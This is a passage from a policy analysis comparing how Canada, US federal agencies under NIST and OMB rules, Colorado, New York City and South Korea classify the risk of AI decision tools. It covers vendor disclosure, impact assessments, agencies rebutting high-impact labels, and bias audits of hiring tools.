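The directive gives departments some ways to check vendors' answers. Under the 2023 text, a department that uses proprietary software must obtain every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to access and test the software, and to let outsiders audit it. This goes further than the AI Act's rules for deployers, who normally receive only instructions for use.

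The right to test has two weaknesses as a check on the tier. It applies when a specific audit, investigation, inspection or court case makes access necessary, and by then the department has usually chosen the tier and launched the system. Some vendors may be unable to hand over what the directive asks for. Before the rules took effect for new systems in 2020, the law firm Osler warned that companies selling online services might have no self-contained software package to deliver. The problem is probably worse for a vendor whose product sends each case to another company's language model, because the vendor does not have the model.

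The current guidance advises departments to ask their lawyers, before buying a system, whether trade secrets could limit their ability to access and test it.

Peer reviewers are the outsiders most likely to notice a wrong answer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers from governments, universities, civil society organisations and private companies. The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. Until at least 2024, it could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The fourth review proposed ending this option because a journal was unlikely to examine a system's ethics as well as its technology. It also proposed that reviewers examine the impact assessment and its supporting documents, which would let them question the score.

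But reviewers see only systems at level II or above, so they never see a system that a department wrongly scores at level I. Publication is the only one of these checks that applies at every level without someone starting an investigation. The department must post the final assessment on the government's Open Government Portal before the system goes into use. Anyone can then read the answers, but a reader who has never seen the product can mostly judge only whether they are plausible.

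### A level I system and its margin

Departments publish assessments such as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an Employment Insurance tool. The tool identifies claims that a recalculation would not change, so that officers can concentrate on the others. The department gave it a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, and the result was level I.

The department probably used the earlier scale, on which the tool's 30 points out of 126 come to just under 24%. Three more points would have put the tool at level II, which requires a peer review and a notice to clients. The mitigation score was 63% of the old maximum, too low to reduce the risk score.

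According to the assessment, officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But level I required no notice to clients, so they could easily not have known that software was involved in their case. If the tool wrongly set a claim aside, this safeguard worked only if the client noticed and asked.

### How many systems have an assessment

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many systems in use have completed assessments, or an analysis of how the assessments are distributed across the four levels. It is therefore impossible to say how often departments file late, fail to file or choose too low a level.

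The best available list of systems is the federal AI Register, which the government released in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. The entries came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 39% of the systems were in use and 44% were still in development.

Comparing the 409 systems with the number of assessments on the portal would make compliance look worse than it is. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and many of these, such as legal research assistants, don't support decisions about particular people. Other systems in the Register do, such as a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers. A fair count would start with the roughly 160 systems already in use, pick out those that help decide individual cases, and look for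 an assessment of each one.

Such a count would still miss any system that a department had never disclosed anywhere, because it would be missing from both lists. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* explains that officials compiled the Register from existing sources, including the published impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament.

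The Register is more useful as evidence of how departments describe the systems they buy. Outside vendors developed 38.1% of the systems and departments developed 43.3%. Microsoft accounted for 46 entries. Almost a quarter of all entries did not specify what data the system used. Das and colleagues found that the entries for two vendor-built security products, one of which looks for prohibited items in air transport, gave little information about data and users. They accept that some of this vagueness may be deliberate, but ask whether the people operating these systems know more than the entries disclose.

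Other entries read as if the department had copied them from the vendor. One includes the line "all content is maintained within the Westlaw platform", which concerns confidentiality and reveals little about how well the tool works. Many entries, including some for systems that classify or summarise documents, list no errors or limitations. Das and colleagues studied the Register, not the assessments, whose questions are far more detailed. But the same departments complete both, and a department that can't say what data a product uses will struggle to answer the data questions, which carry 55 points.

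### What the official reviews changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the directive four times since 2020. In the third review, in 2022, it recommended that departments publish their assessments and peer review summaries before a system launches. The government amended the directive in April 2023, widening its scope and adding measures on bias testing, explanation and peer review.

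The fourth review, in autumn 2024, dealt more directly with compliance, which it aimed to "increase and verify". This aim suggests that the Secretariat did not reliably know how well departments were following the rules. The review proposed that a senior official in each department approve every assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these summaries. The review also proposed that departments record complaints and the cases in which staff overrule a system, and that the directive cover offices it had exempted, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

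The government says its June 2025 amendments strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. At least some of the proposals were adopted, since the current guidance requires departments to approve their assessments as well as update them, and refers to a second reporting duty that was not in the 2023 text.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page lists a guide written to improve the consistency and quality of departments' answers to the questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reports that the officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress.

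None of the fourth review's main proposals deals with the instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score, which was still in the guidance in May 2026. A senior official who signs an assessment takes responsibility for the answers, and so may press the vendor harder. But officials sign assessments only for systems that the department has recognised as falling under the directive. The yearly overview has the same limit, because it relies on the reports departments have filed.

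## The NIST framework and US federal agencies

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page. An organisation that follows the framework decides how much risk it is willing to bear, which NIST calls its risk tolerance, and then judges whether each AI system stays within that limit. The framework has no scores or tiers, whereas in Canada a department's answers produce a score that determines the risk tier.

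The framework divides this work into four functions. GOVERN covers policies and responsibilities, MAP covers a system's context and possible harms, MEASURE covers testing, and MANAGE covers what the organisation does about the risks. Two competing employers could take the same tool for ranking job applicants through all four, and one could find the risk acceptable while the other finds it too high. Both would have followed the framework, whereas under the AI Act the tool is high-risk for both.

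### What the framework expects of buyers

Three parts of the framework concern bought systems. GOVERN 6 calls for policies on third-party software and data, and for contingency plans in case a supplier's high-risk system fails. The framework sets no test for "high-risk", so each organisation decides which systems need a plan. MAP 4 calls for the organisation to identify the risks of every component, including suppliers' components, and to document its controls. MANAGE 3 calls for it to keep monitoring bought systems, including any pretrained models they contain.

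The buyer has to do all of this work, and the framework gives it no right to information from the vendor. NIST lists third-party systems as one reason AI risk is hard to measure. It warns that a developer's risk measures may not match those of the organisation using the system, and that the developer "may not be transparent about the risk metrics or methodologies it used".

NIST also correctly cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low, but a buyer with an unanswered questionnaire still has to choose a tier. The framework permits assuming the worst, as Milgrom's sceptical buyer would, or choosing the lowest score, as the Canadian instructions direct departments to do.

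Organisations can adapt the framework to a particular setting, such as hiring or fair housing, by writing a profile. NIST says a profile reflects the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so a small buyer may reasonably plan to check less. NIST's profile for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks and suggests actions for each. One of these risks is the use of outside components that the organisation cannot trace or has not vetted. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Those edits would not affect the parts on suppliers.

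### The "high-impact" test

US federal agencies have less freedom because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president, makes them categorize their AI uses. The current rules are in OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An AI use is "high-impact" if the agency relies on the system's output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, binding or otherwise important effect on people's rights or safety. The memo excludes national security systems, and its high-impact rules do not bind the intelligence agencies.

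For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review
- monitor it in use
- train its operators
- provide human oversight
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

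Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer has certified them.

In its memo, OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting fraud against government services, and hiring federal staff. But the presumption applies only when AI serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an official who thinks a tool merely informs the decision can set the presumption aside for that reason alone. OMB recognises elsewhere in the memo that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision.

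This wording is narrower than the Biden administration's. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the 2024 memo also used "principal basis" to define its riskiest categories. But agencies then had to report systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). A score that a caseworker reads before deciding clearly influences the outcome, though the caseworker may deny that it was a principal basis.

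### Who can remove the label

An "appropriate agency official" can decide that a use on the list is not high-impact. The official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time. OMB sees the reasoning only if it asks, and nobody outside the agency has to agree. But the agency must publish a summary of each decision and its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

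A chief AI officer can also keep the label and waive one or more of the minimum practices. To do so, the officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer broader powers. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets that officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The directive requires waivers to be consistent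 with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply, but they do not cover bans that the department wrote for itself.

### What agencies can demand from vendors

M-25-22 is a companion memo on procurement. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, it requires contracts to let agencies regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, and to be consistent with the minimum practices. OMB encourages agencies to ask vendors for their own regular assessments, but does not require it. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, wrote AI-specific contract terms to take effect on 19 October 2026. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, notes that the terms include changes industry groups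 had requested.

M-25-21 also encourages agencies, where practicable, to record a product's known limits and the origin of its training data, and to make sure that vendors have not trained on the test data. Buyers will struggle to check this, since no company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data.

OMB requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test the system anyway, either by querying the service and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor runs the test, but the agency can strengthen it by withholding the correct answers. A benefits agency, for example, could send 200 old claims without their outcomes and count the errors in the tool's output. The vendor could not choose cases that favor its tool, because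 the agency would pick the claims.

Agencies' duty to test gives them an advantage over deployers under the AI Act, where the vendor does the testing and the deployer mostly reads the vendor's account of it. But the duty begins only after an agency has applied the risk label.

### What the inventories show

Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which OMB combines into one list. In 2025 the list contained more than 3,600 uses, including pilots and projects still in development. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3%. In 2024, under the older categories, there were 351, or 16.5%.

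The share varies widely between agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the figure for Veterans Affairs. *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* and *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, both from the government technology news site FedScoop, give the figures for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and NASA.

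| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | About 370 | 215 | About 58% |
| HHS | Nearly 450 | 2 | Under 1% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | Under 1% |
| All agencies | Over 3,600 | 445 | 12.3% |

Some of this variation reflects different work. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and NASA told FedScoop that most of its uses are in research. HHS is harder to explain, because Brookings found that 89 of its uses supported health and medical services. HHS also downgraded several systems that it had previously considered risky, while Veterans Affairs applies the label even to a call-centre voicebot. The two departments probably interpret the test differently, but the inventories are not enough to prove it. Most entries do not name the developer, so a reader can seldom tell whether two agencies bought the same product.

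Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the systems labeled high-risk in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, while eight other systems gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded systems included one that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system's output was not a principal basis for a decision.

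Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and FedScoop found that some removed high-impact labels. The timing is suspicious, since removing a label takes far less work than testing a system and writing an impact assessment, though an agency may have corrected an honest mistake after looking closely at a system for the first time.

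About 1,600 entries name a developer, and contractors worked on 63% of those systems, alone or with agency staff. Among systems in full use, the share is 72%. To explain the higher share, Brookings suggests that agencies may be developing more of their newer projects themselves, or may struggle to turn their own prototypes into working systems.

Ordinary commercial products are even less visible. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf AI in bulk because listing every instance would be impracticable, but it requires them to report high-impact uses individually. If staff use an office AI assistant to assess benefit claims and nobody recognises this as high-impact, the agency can end up reporting it only as part of the bulk entry.

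The high-impact label does not guarantee that the evidence exists either. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information, such as details of testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals. This figure covers only what agencies disclosed, so some may have tested their systems without reporting it, and agencies have added details since the deadline. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its precautions the year before, and that the loss of detail made her less confident that staff were still taking them.

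### Hiring tools that "support" a decision

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, advised agencies that most hiring AI is not high-impact. Its memo covers software that writes job announcements, evaluates applicants, checks files before an offer and analyses hiring figures. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

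OPM accepts that OMB presumes hiring tools to be high-impact. It argues that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not remove the high-impact label; the official's own review must justify the decision.

This test is sensible for a single decision that someone actually reviews, but it works badly for rankings. Suppose a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50. The official can justify choosing among those 50, but the other 450 lost their chance because of the ranking, and no person's reasoning supports that result.

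The test also assumes that the official can evaluate the tool's logic, which for a bought tool depends on what the vendor discloses. An official who receives a score and a note that the method is proprietary can't evaluate the logic, so by OPM's own reasoning the tool should be classed as high-impact. Where the deployer sets the category, a vendor's failure to disclose its method can therefore put the tool in a higher one, provided that officials apply the test strictly.

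Vendors often describe their products as "support only", a claim that has more effect under US federal rules than under the AI Act. It did not change the AI Act tier of the municipality's tool. A federal agency, however, could use it to argue that a tool is not a principal basis for hiring and needs none of the minimum practices, even if its officials, like the municipality's recruiters, cannot correct a score.

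Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that OPM exempts tools that assess and recommend candidates, since these are likely to heavily influence the hiring decision. Brännström and colleagues' findings support that concern. They do not show how often recruiters follow a ranking, but an agency could measure this by comparing its officials' choices with the tool's list.

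### When auditors question a label

Most official reviews of the inventories have checked whether agencies filled them in. In an earlier review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told 15 agencies to add missing information to their inventories. In February 2026 it found that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). An earlier audit by the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found 66 AI uses that staff had left out of the public version without a formal justification.

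A complete entry can still contain little information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to send faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems run by the border agency. ICE labels the app high-impact but acknowledges in its entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. It also confirms that "sufficient monitoring protocols" for harm exist, but gives no results. ICE is in much the same position as a company that has bought another firm's model, except that its supplier belongs to the same department.

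Another ICE tool, ELITE, extracts addresses from records such as warrants to produce leads. OMB presumes such tools are high-impact, but the department decided that ELITE is not, noting that officers check the leads before acting. Officers can check whether an address is current, but they are less likely to notice an address the tool missed.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the use high-impact, while managers disagreed even though the software could flag loans as fraudulent. The pilot was missing from the agency's AI inventory, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. It had published its first inventory only in March 2026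 (GAO, 2026).

The managers' position was weak because detecting fraud against government services is on OMB's list. The exemption for pilots would have been a better defence if the chief AI officer had certified this one. But in July SBA (2026) announced a new phase that formalised the pilot. The agency has since accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to identify high-impact uses.

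The reported disagreement was about how much the software's flags would count, not about what the software was for or anything Palantir had written. A better vendor document would not have settled it, because the answer depends on what the agency's investigators do with a flagged loan.

### How much freedom should organisations have?

The main reason to let organisations set their own risk tolerance is that harm depends on the setting. Langevin notes that the dangers of a clinical tool differ from those of a benefits system, so agencies need room to judge risks in their own context. Fixed lists also go out of date. The EU, for example, amended its rules on high-risk systems before they had begun to apply. OMB at least lets agencies go beyond its list, so an official who sees a new danger can apply the label without waiting for the list to change.

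But agencies can judge risk differently and still be equally careful. Langevin warns that if each agency designs its own process, the differences between them will reflect staff and money more than risk. Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying risky systems, and the General Services Administration has a safety team that reviews them. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that uses AI in criminal justice, was still developing its procedures.

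Because each organization sets its own risk tolerance, risk labels are also hard to compare. If a vendor writes that its product presents "low risk under the NIST framework", the buyer learns only that the vendor found the risk acceptable. The buyer and the people the product might harm could have a much lower tolerance. A buyer should ask what limit the vendor set and what evidence it had, because the phrase specifies neither.

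The framework also does not specify how much evidence a conclusion needs. One hospital might test a triage tool on its own patients, while another reads the vendor's summary, and both could record that the risk is within tolerance. Defenders of the framework can reply that the second hospital must still write down its reasoning, which exposes weak evidence to anyone who reads it. The SBA case partly supports them, since an inspector general challenged the managers' reasoning. Most private companies have no comparable overseer, and nobody requires them to publish their assessments.

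Researchers could count the 110 rebutted presumptions because federal agencies had to report them publicly. The AI Act's register of claimed exemptions should allow a similar count, but it will omit products that vendors place outside the listed uses altogether.

Friedler would instead ask whether AI is part of a decision, which she told FedScoop is much easier to determine than whether it is a principal basis for one. Her test would leave agencies less room to choose a convenient answer, but it would also cover many minor tools, such as software that translates a routine letter in a case file. Agencies that already struggle to document 445 uses would have many more to document. They could reduce some of the extra work by matching the depth of testing to the possible harm. OPM also reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit them from using a tool.

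## Colorado, New York City and South Korea: who decides whether a tool is covered

Private employers in Colorado and New York City, like US federal agencies, judge for themselves whether a tool influences a decision enough to be regulated, but only the agencies have to report their answer. In South Korea, a company that is unsure can ask the ministry in charge.

Each of these laws has one main category of sensitive uses, whereas the EU AI Act and the Canadian directive have several tiers. The important duties depend on whether a tool falls into the law's main category.

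| Law | Who decides first | What the answer depends on | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | The vendor and the deployer, each for its own duties | How the vendor sold the tool and how far its output affects decisions | The attorney general |
| New York City | The employer | How much weight the employer gives the output | A city department, usually after a complaint |
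| South Korea | The operator | The field of use and the possible harm | The science ministry |

### Colorado's repealed Act and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of "high-risk" systems to run risk management programmes and write an impact assessment for each system every year, using documents that developers would have had to supply. Before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, which replaced it and, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), dropped both the programmes and the assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new law's starting date, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

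An annual assessment would have left a written record of why a deployer trusted a tool. But a deployer with little information would probably have copied much of the record from the vendor, as can happen with the EU's fundamental rights assessment.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, home, loan, insurance or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. A score can count even if other factors matter more, so the argument that it merely informed the decision is much weaker in Colorado than under the federal rules.

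Colorado's exemptions resemble the vendor's claim that its tool "organises applications for human review". One covers tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review of administrative processing. Another covers using a tool to organise information for a reviewer, provided that it produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision. As under the AI Act, the employer therefore has to find out whether the tool ranks applicants in the background.

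The bill also excludes "search" but doesn't define it. Lawmakers probably had ordinary search engines in mind, but the vendor of a CV database could claim the exclusion even if the database sorts its results by estimated suitability. The attorney general may adopt rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and examples, and those rules could settle such cases.

### What Colorado's vendors must hand over

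A vendor must give each deployer of a covered tool a general statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as the vendor knows them, the tool's known limitations, and instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its output. The vendor must also supply the information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to consumers, and say so if it withholds any. It must announce updates likely to change the tool's performance or intended use.

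The list does not include accuracy figures or the results of bias tests. A vendor that knows its tool works badly for older applicants would arguably have to disclose this as a known limitation, but a vendor that has never tested its tool has nothing to disclose. The gaps in vendors' FactSheets could therefore persist under the Colorado law.

The vendor's duty applies only if it marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool to influence such decisions. If an employer uses a product sold as an office assistant to rank applicants, the employer must still give the applicants notices, but the vendor has no duty to the employer. The maker of a component, such as a language model, also has no duty if it does not actually know that another company has built the component into a covered tool.

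Colorado's conditions for exempting a general chat assistant resemble those in the European Commission's draft guidelines. The assistant is exempt if nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using its content for them. A brochure promoting such a use would remove the exemption, even if the policy prohibited it.

### Shared fault

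Colorado's anti-discrimination laws apply whether or not a tool is involved. If a court finds unlawful discrimination in a decision that a covered tool materially influenced, SB 26-189 requires it to divide liability between the vendor and the deployer according to their relative fault. The vendor is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

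This gives vendors a reason to be open about a tool's weaknesses, more directly than the schemes in Canada, Washington or Brussels do. Suppose an employer using the tool rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with foreign degrees, which amounts to unlawful discrimination by national origin. If the vendor's documents warned that the tool misreads foreign qualifications, the vendor can argue that most of the fault lies with the employer for ignoring the warning. If the vendor knew about the problem and didn't disclose it, the employer can use that against the vendor. Vendors could also respond by listing every possible limitation, which would protect them in court but give employers little useful information.

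The bill voids any clause in a contract between vendor and deployer that protects either party against damages for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. A vendor that met its documentation duties can still demand protection against uses it never intended. The rule restricts warranties, Grossman's remedy for hidden quality, but a promise to cover the costs of a wrong classification would probably remain valid because it does not concern damages for discrimination.

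### What a Colorado deployer risks by saying no

A deployer that decides a tool is not covered need not tell people that it uses the tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, let them correct their data, or offer a human review. In such a review, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must "not default to the system output". The deployer also has no reason to keep the records that others must hold for three years, so there may be little left to show why it decided the tool was not covered.

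A deployer that gets this wrong will probably face only mild consequences. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and if a violation can be cured, the deployer gets a notice and 60 days to correct it. A deployer that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period, which expires for everyone in 2030. Until then, an employer whose mistake was honest, or appears to have been, may only have to start complying. The General Assembly provided $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, assuming the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

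The bill states that a deployer's compliance is not a defence to discrimination claims. The best reason for an employer to treat a doubtful tool as covered is that doing so strengthens its claim to the vendor's documents. If the employer tells the vendor in writing that the tool influences hiring decisions, the vendor will find it harder to deny knowing about that use.

Hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law are largely exempt, except for employment decisions. Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees are also largely exempt.

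### New York City's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the duties fall on employers because the city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere.

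New York City's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool, and each gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions. The first gives the interview 35% and references 25%, so the score is the heaviest factor and New York City's law applies. The second gives the interview 45% and references 15%, so the law does not apply unless the employer sometimes uses the score to overrule the other criteria. The vendor's documents are identical, and an applicant cannot tell which employer she is dealing with. In Colorado, both employers would probably have to comply with the state's law.

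The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that screening counts as an employment decision, a question that the US government's guidance on hiring leaves open. An employer that lets a score alone reduce 500 applicants to 50 therefore needs an audit, even if people carefully choose among the 50. But the city's law does not apply to software that searches a bank of CVs and invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

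### Audits that vendors arrange

The employer must make sure that an audit exists, but the vendor may commission it and coordinate data collection. The auditor may not work for either company or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The department keeps no list of approved auditors. The law does not require an employer to change anything if the results are bad.

The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Under a rule of thumb in US federal employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

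Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. Just over half of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers can use this information, but there are several reasons to treat it with caution:

- The data may come from other employers. An employer may rely on pooled data if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained, and reports posted by four companies appeared to include results from the same analyses of one vendor's tools.
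- Some data do not come from real applicants. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real cases. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function.
- The calculation may not match the employer's use. For tools that score people, the auditor compares how many in each group score above the median, although an employer may interview only the top tenth.
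- Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing information could change the ratios. In the example above, suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 120, and the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. If it selected them all, the rate would be 65 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1.08. Of the ratios for which the researchers could make this calculation, 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that it is extreme to assume that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share dropped to 28%.

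An audit under Local Law 144 is thus only partly independent. An outside auditor does the calculation, but the vendor may have hired the auditor and gathered the data, and the auditor normally has no access to the vendor's training data or software. An employer that wants to know about its own hiring has to insist on an audit of its own applicants, which the law only partly requires.

### Why a missing audit proves little

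In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings, asked the employers about anything the students had missed, and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

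Anywhere from none to nearly all of the other 253 could have been breaking the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may give its tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may still be waiting for its auditor, or have posted the report somewhere hard to find on its website. Others may not know about the law or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

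Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which suggests that its scope explains a good deal. The employers that replied may not be typical, and nobody checked their reasoning. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Others assured applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that does not exempt a tool whose output counts for more than any other factor.

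The published results may be the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. This is compatible with the later finding that half of all audits contained a low ratio, because one audit can include dozens of ratios. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market would fall below the threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it.

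An employer also has an incentive to decide that its tool is not covered. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs far more. An employer that decides its tool is not covered saves the cost of an audit and avoids creating evidence against itself. But it also never learns whether the tool is biased, and discrimination law still applies to its decisions.

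### New York's enforcement record

The city department could in principle reject an employer's reading of the law, but it has relied on complaints, and applicants rarely know enough to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

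The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one instance of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential instances in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This matters for coverage too, because if officials missed problems in documents they had in front of them, they were unlikely to catch an employer that had posted nothing and had a plausible account of how it weighs a score.

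The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Interviews would help more than documents, because the weight of a score depends on how recruiters use it. The city could also require employers to file a short statement when they consider a scoring tool they use exempt. The EU will require something similar from vendors that claim an Article 6(3) exemption. For now, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

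### South Korea: asking the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), AI is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed areas. These include energy, medical devices, student assessment, and evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments".

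A tool that scores job applicants clearly fits the Korean definition. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format is harder to place, because it is also used in hiring but arguably evaluates nobody. Unlike New York's definition, the Korean one does not depend on how much weight a recruiter gives the output, so an employer has less room to avoid coverage through how it describes its own procedures.

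In South Korea, the operator has to judge before deployment whether its AI is high-impact. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, describes the companies covered by the AI Basic Act as AI developers and deployers. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that an operator in doubt may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to assess the system. The International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, reports that the ministry has also published guidelines on making this judgement and supports a help desk.

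None of the other laws in this comparison has such a procedure. It can correct an honest misreading of the law before anyone is harmed, and it helps small companies without specialist lawyers most. If the ministry publishes its answers, other operators could also use them as examples.

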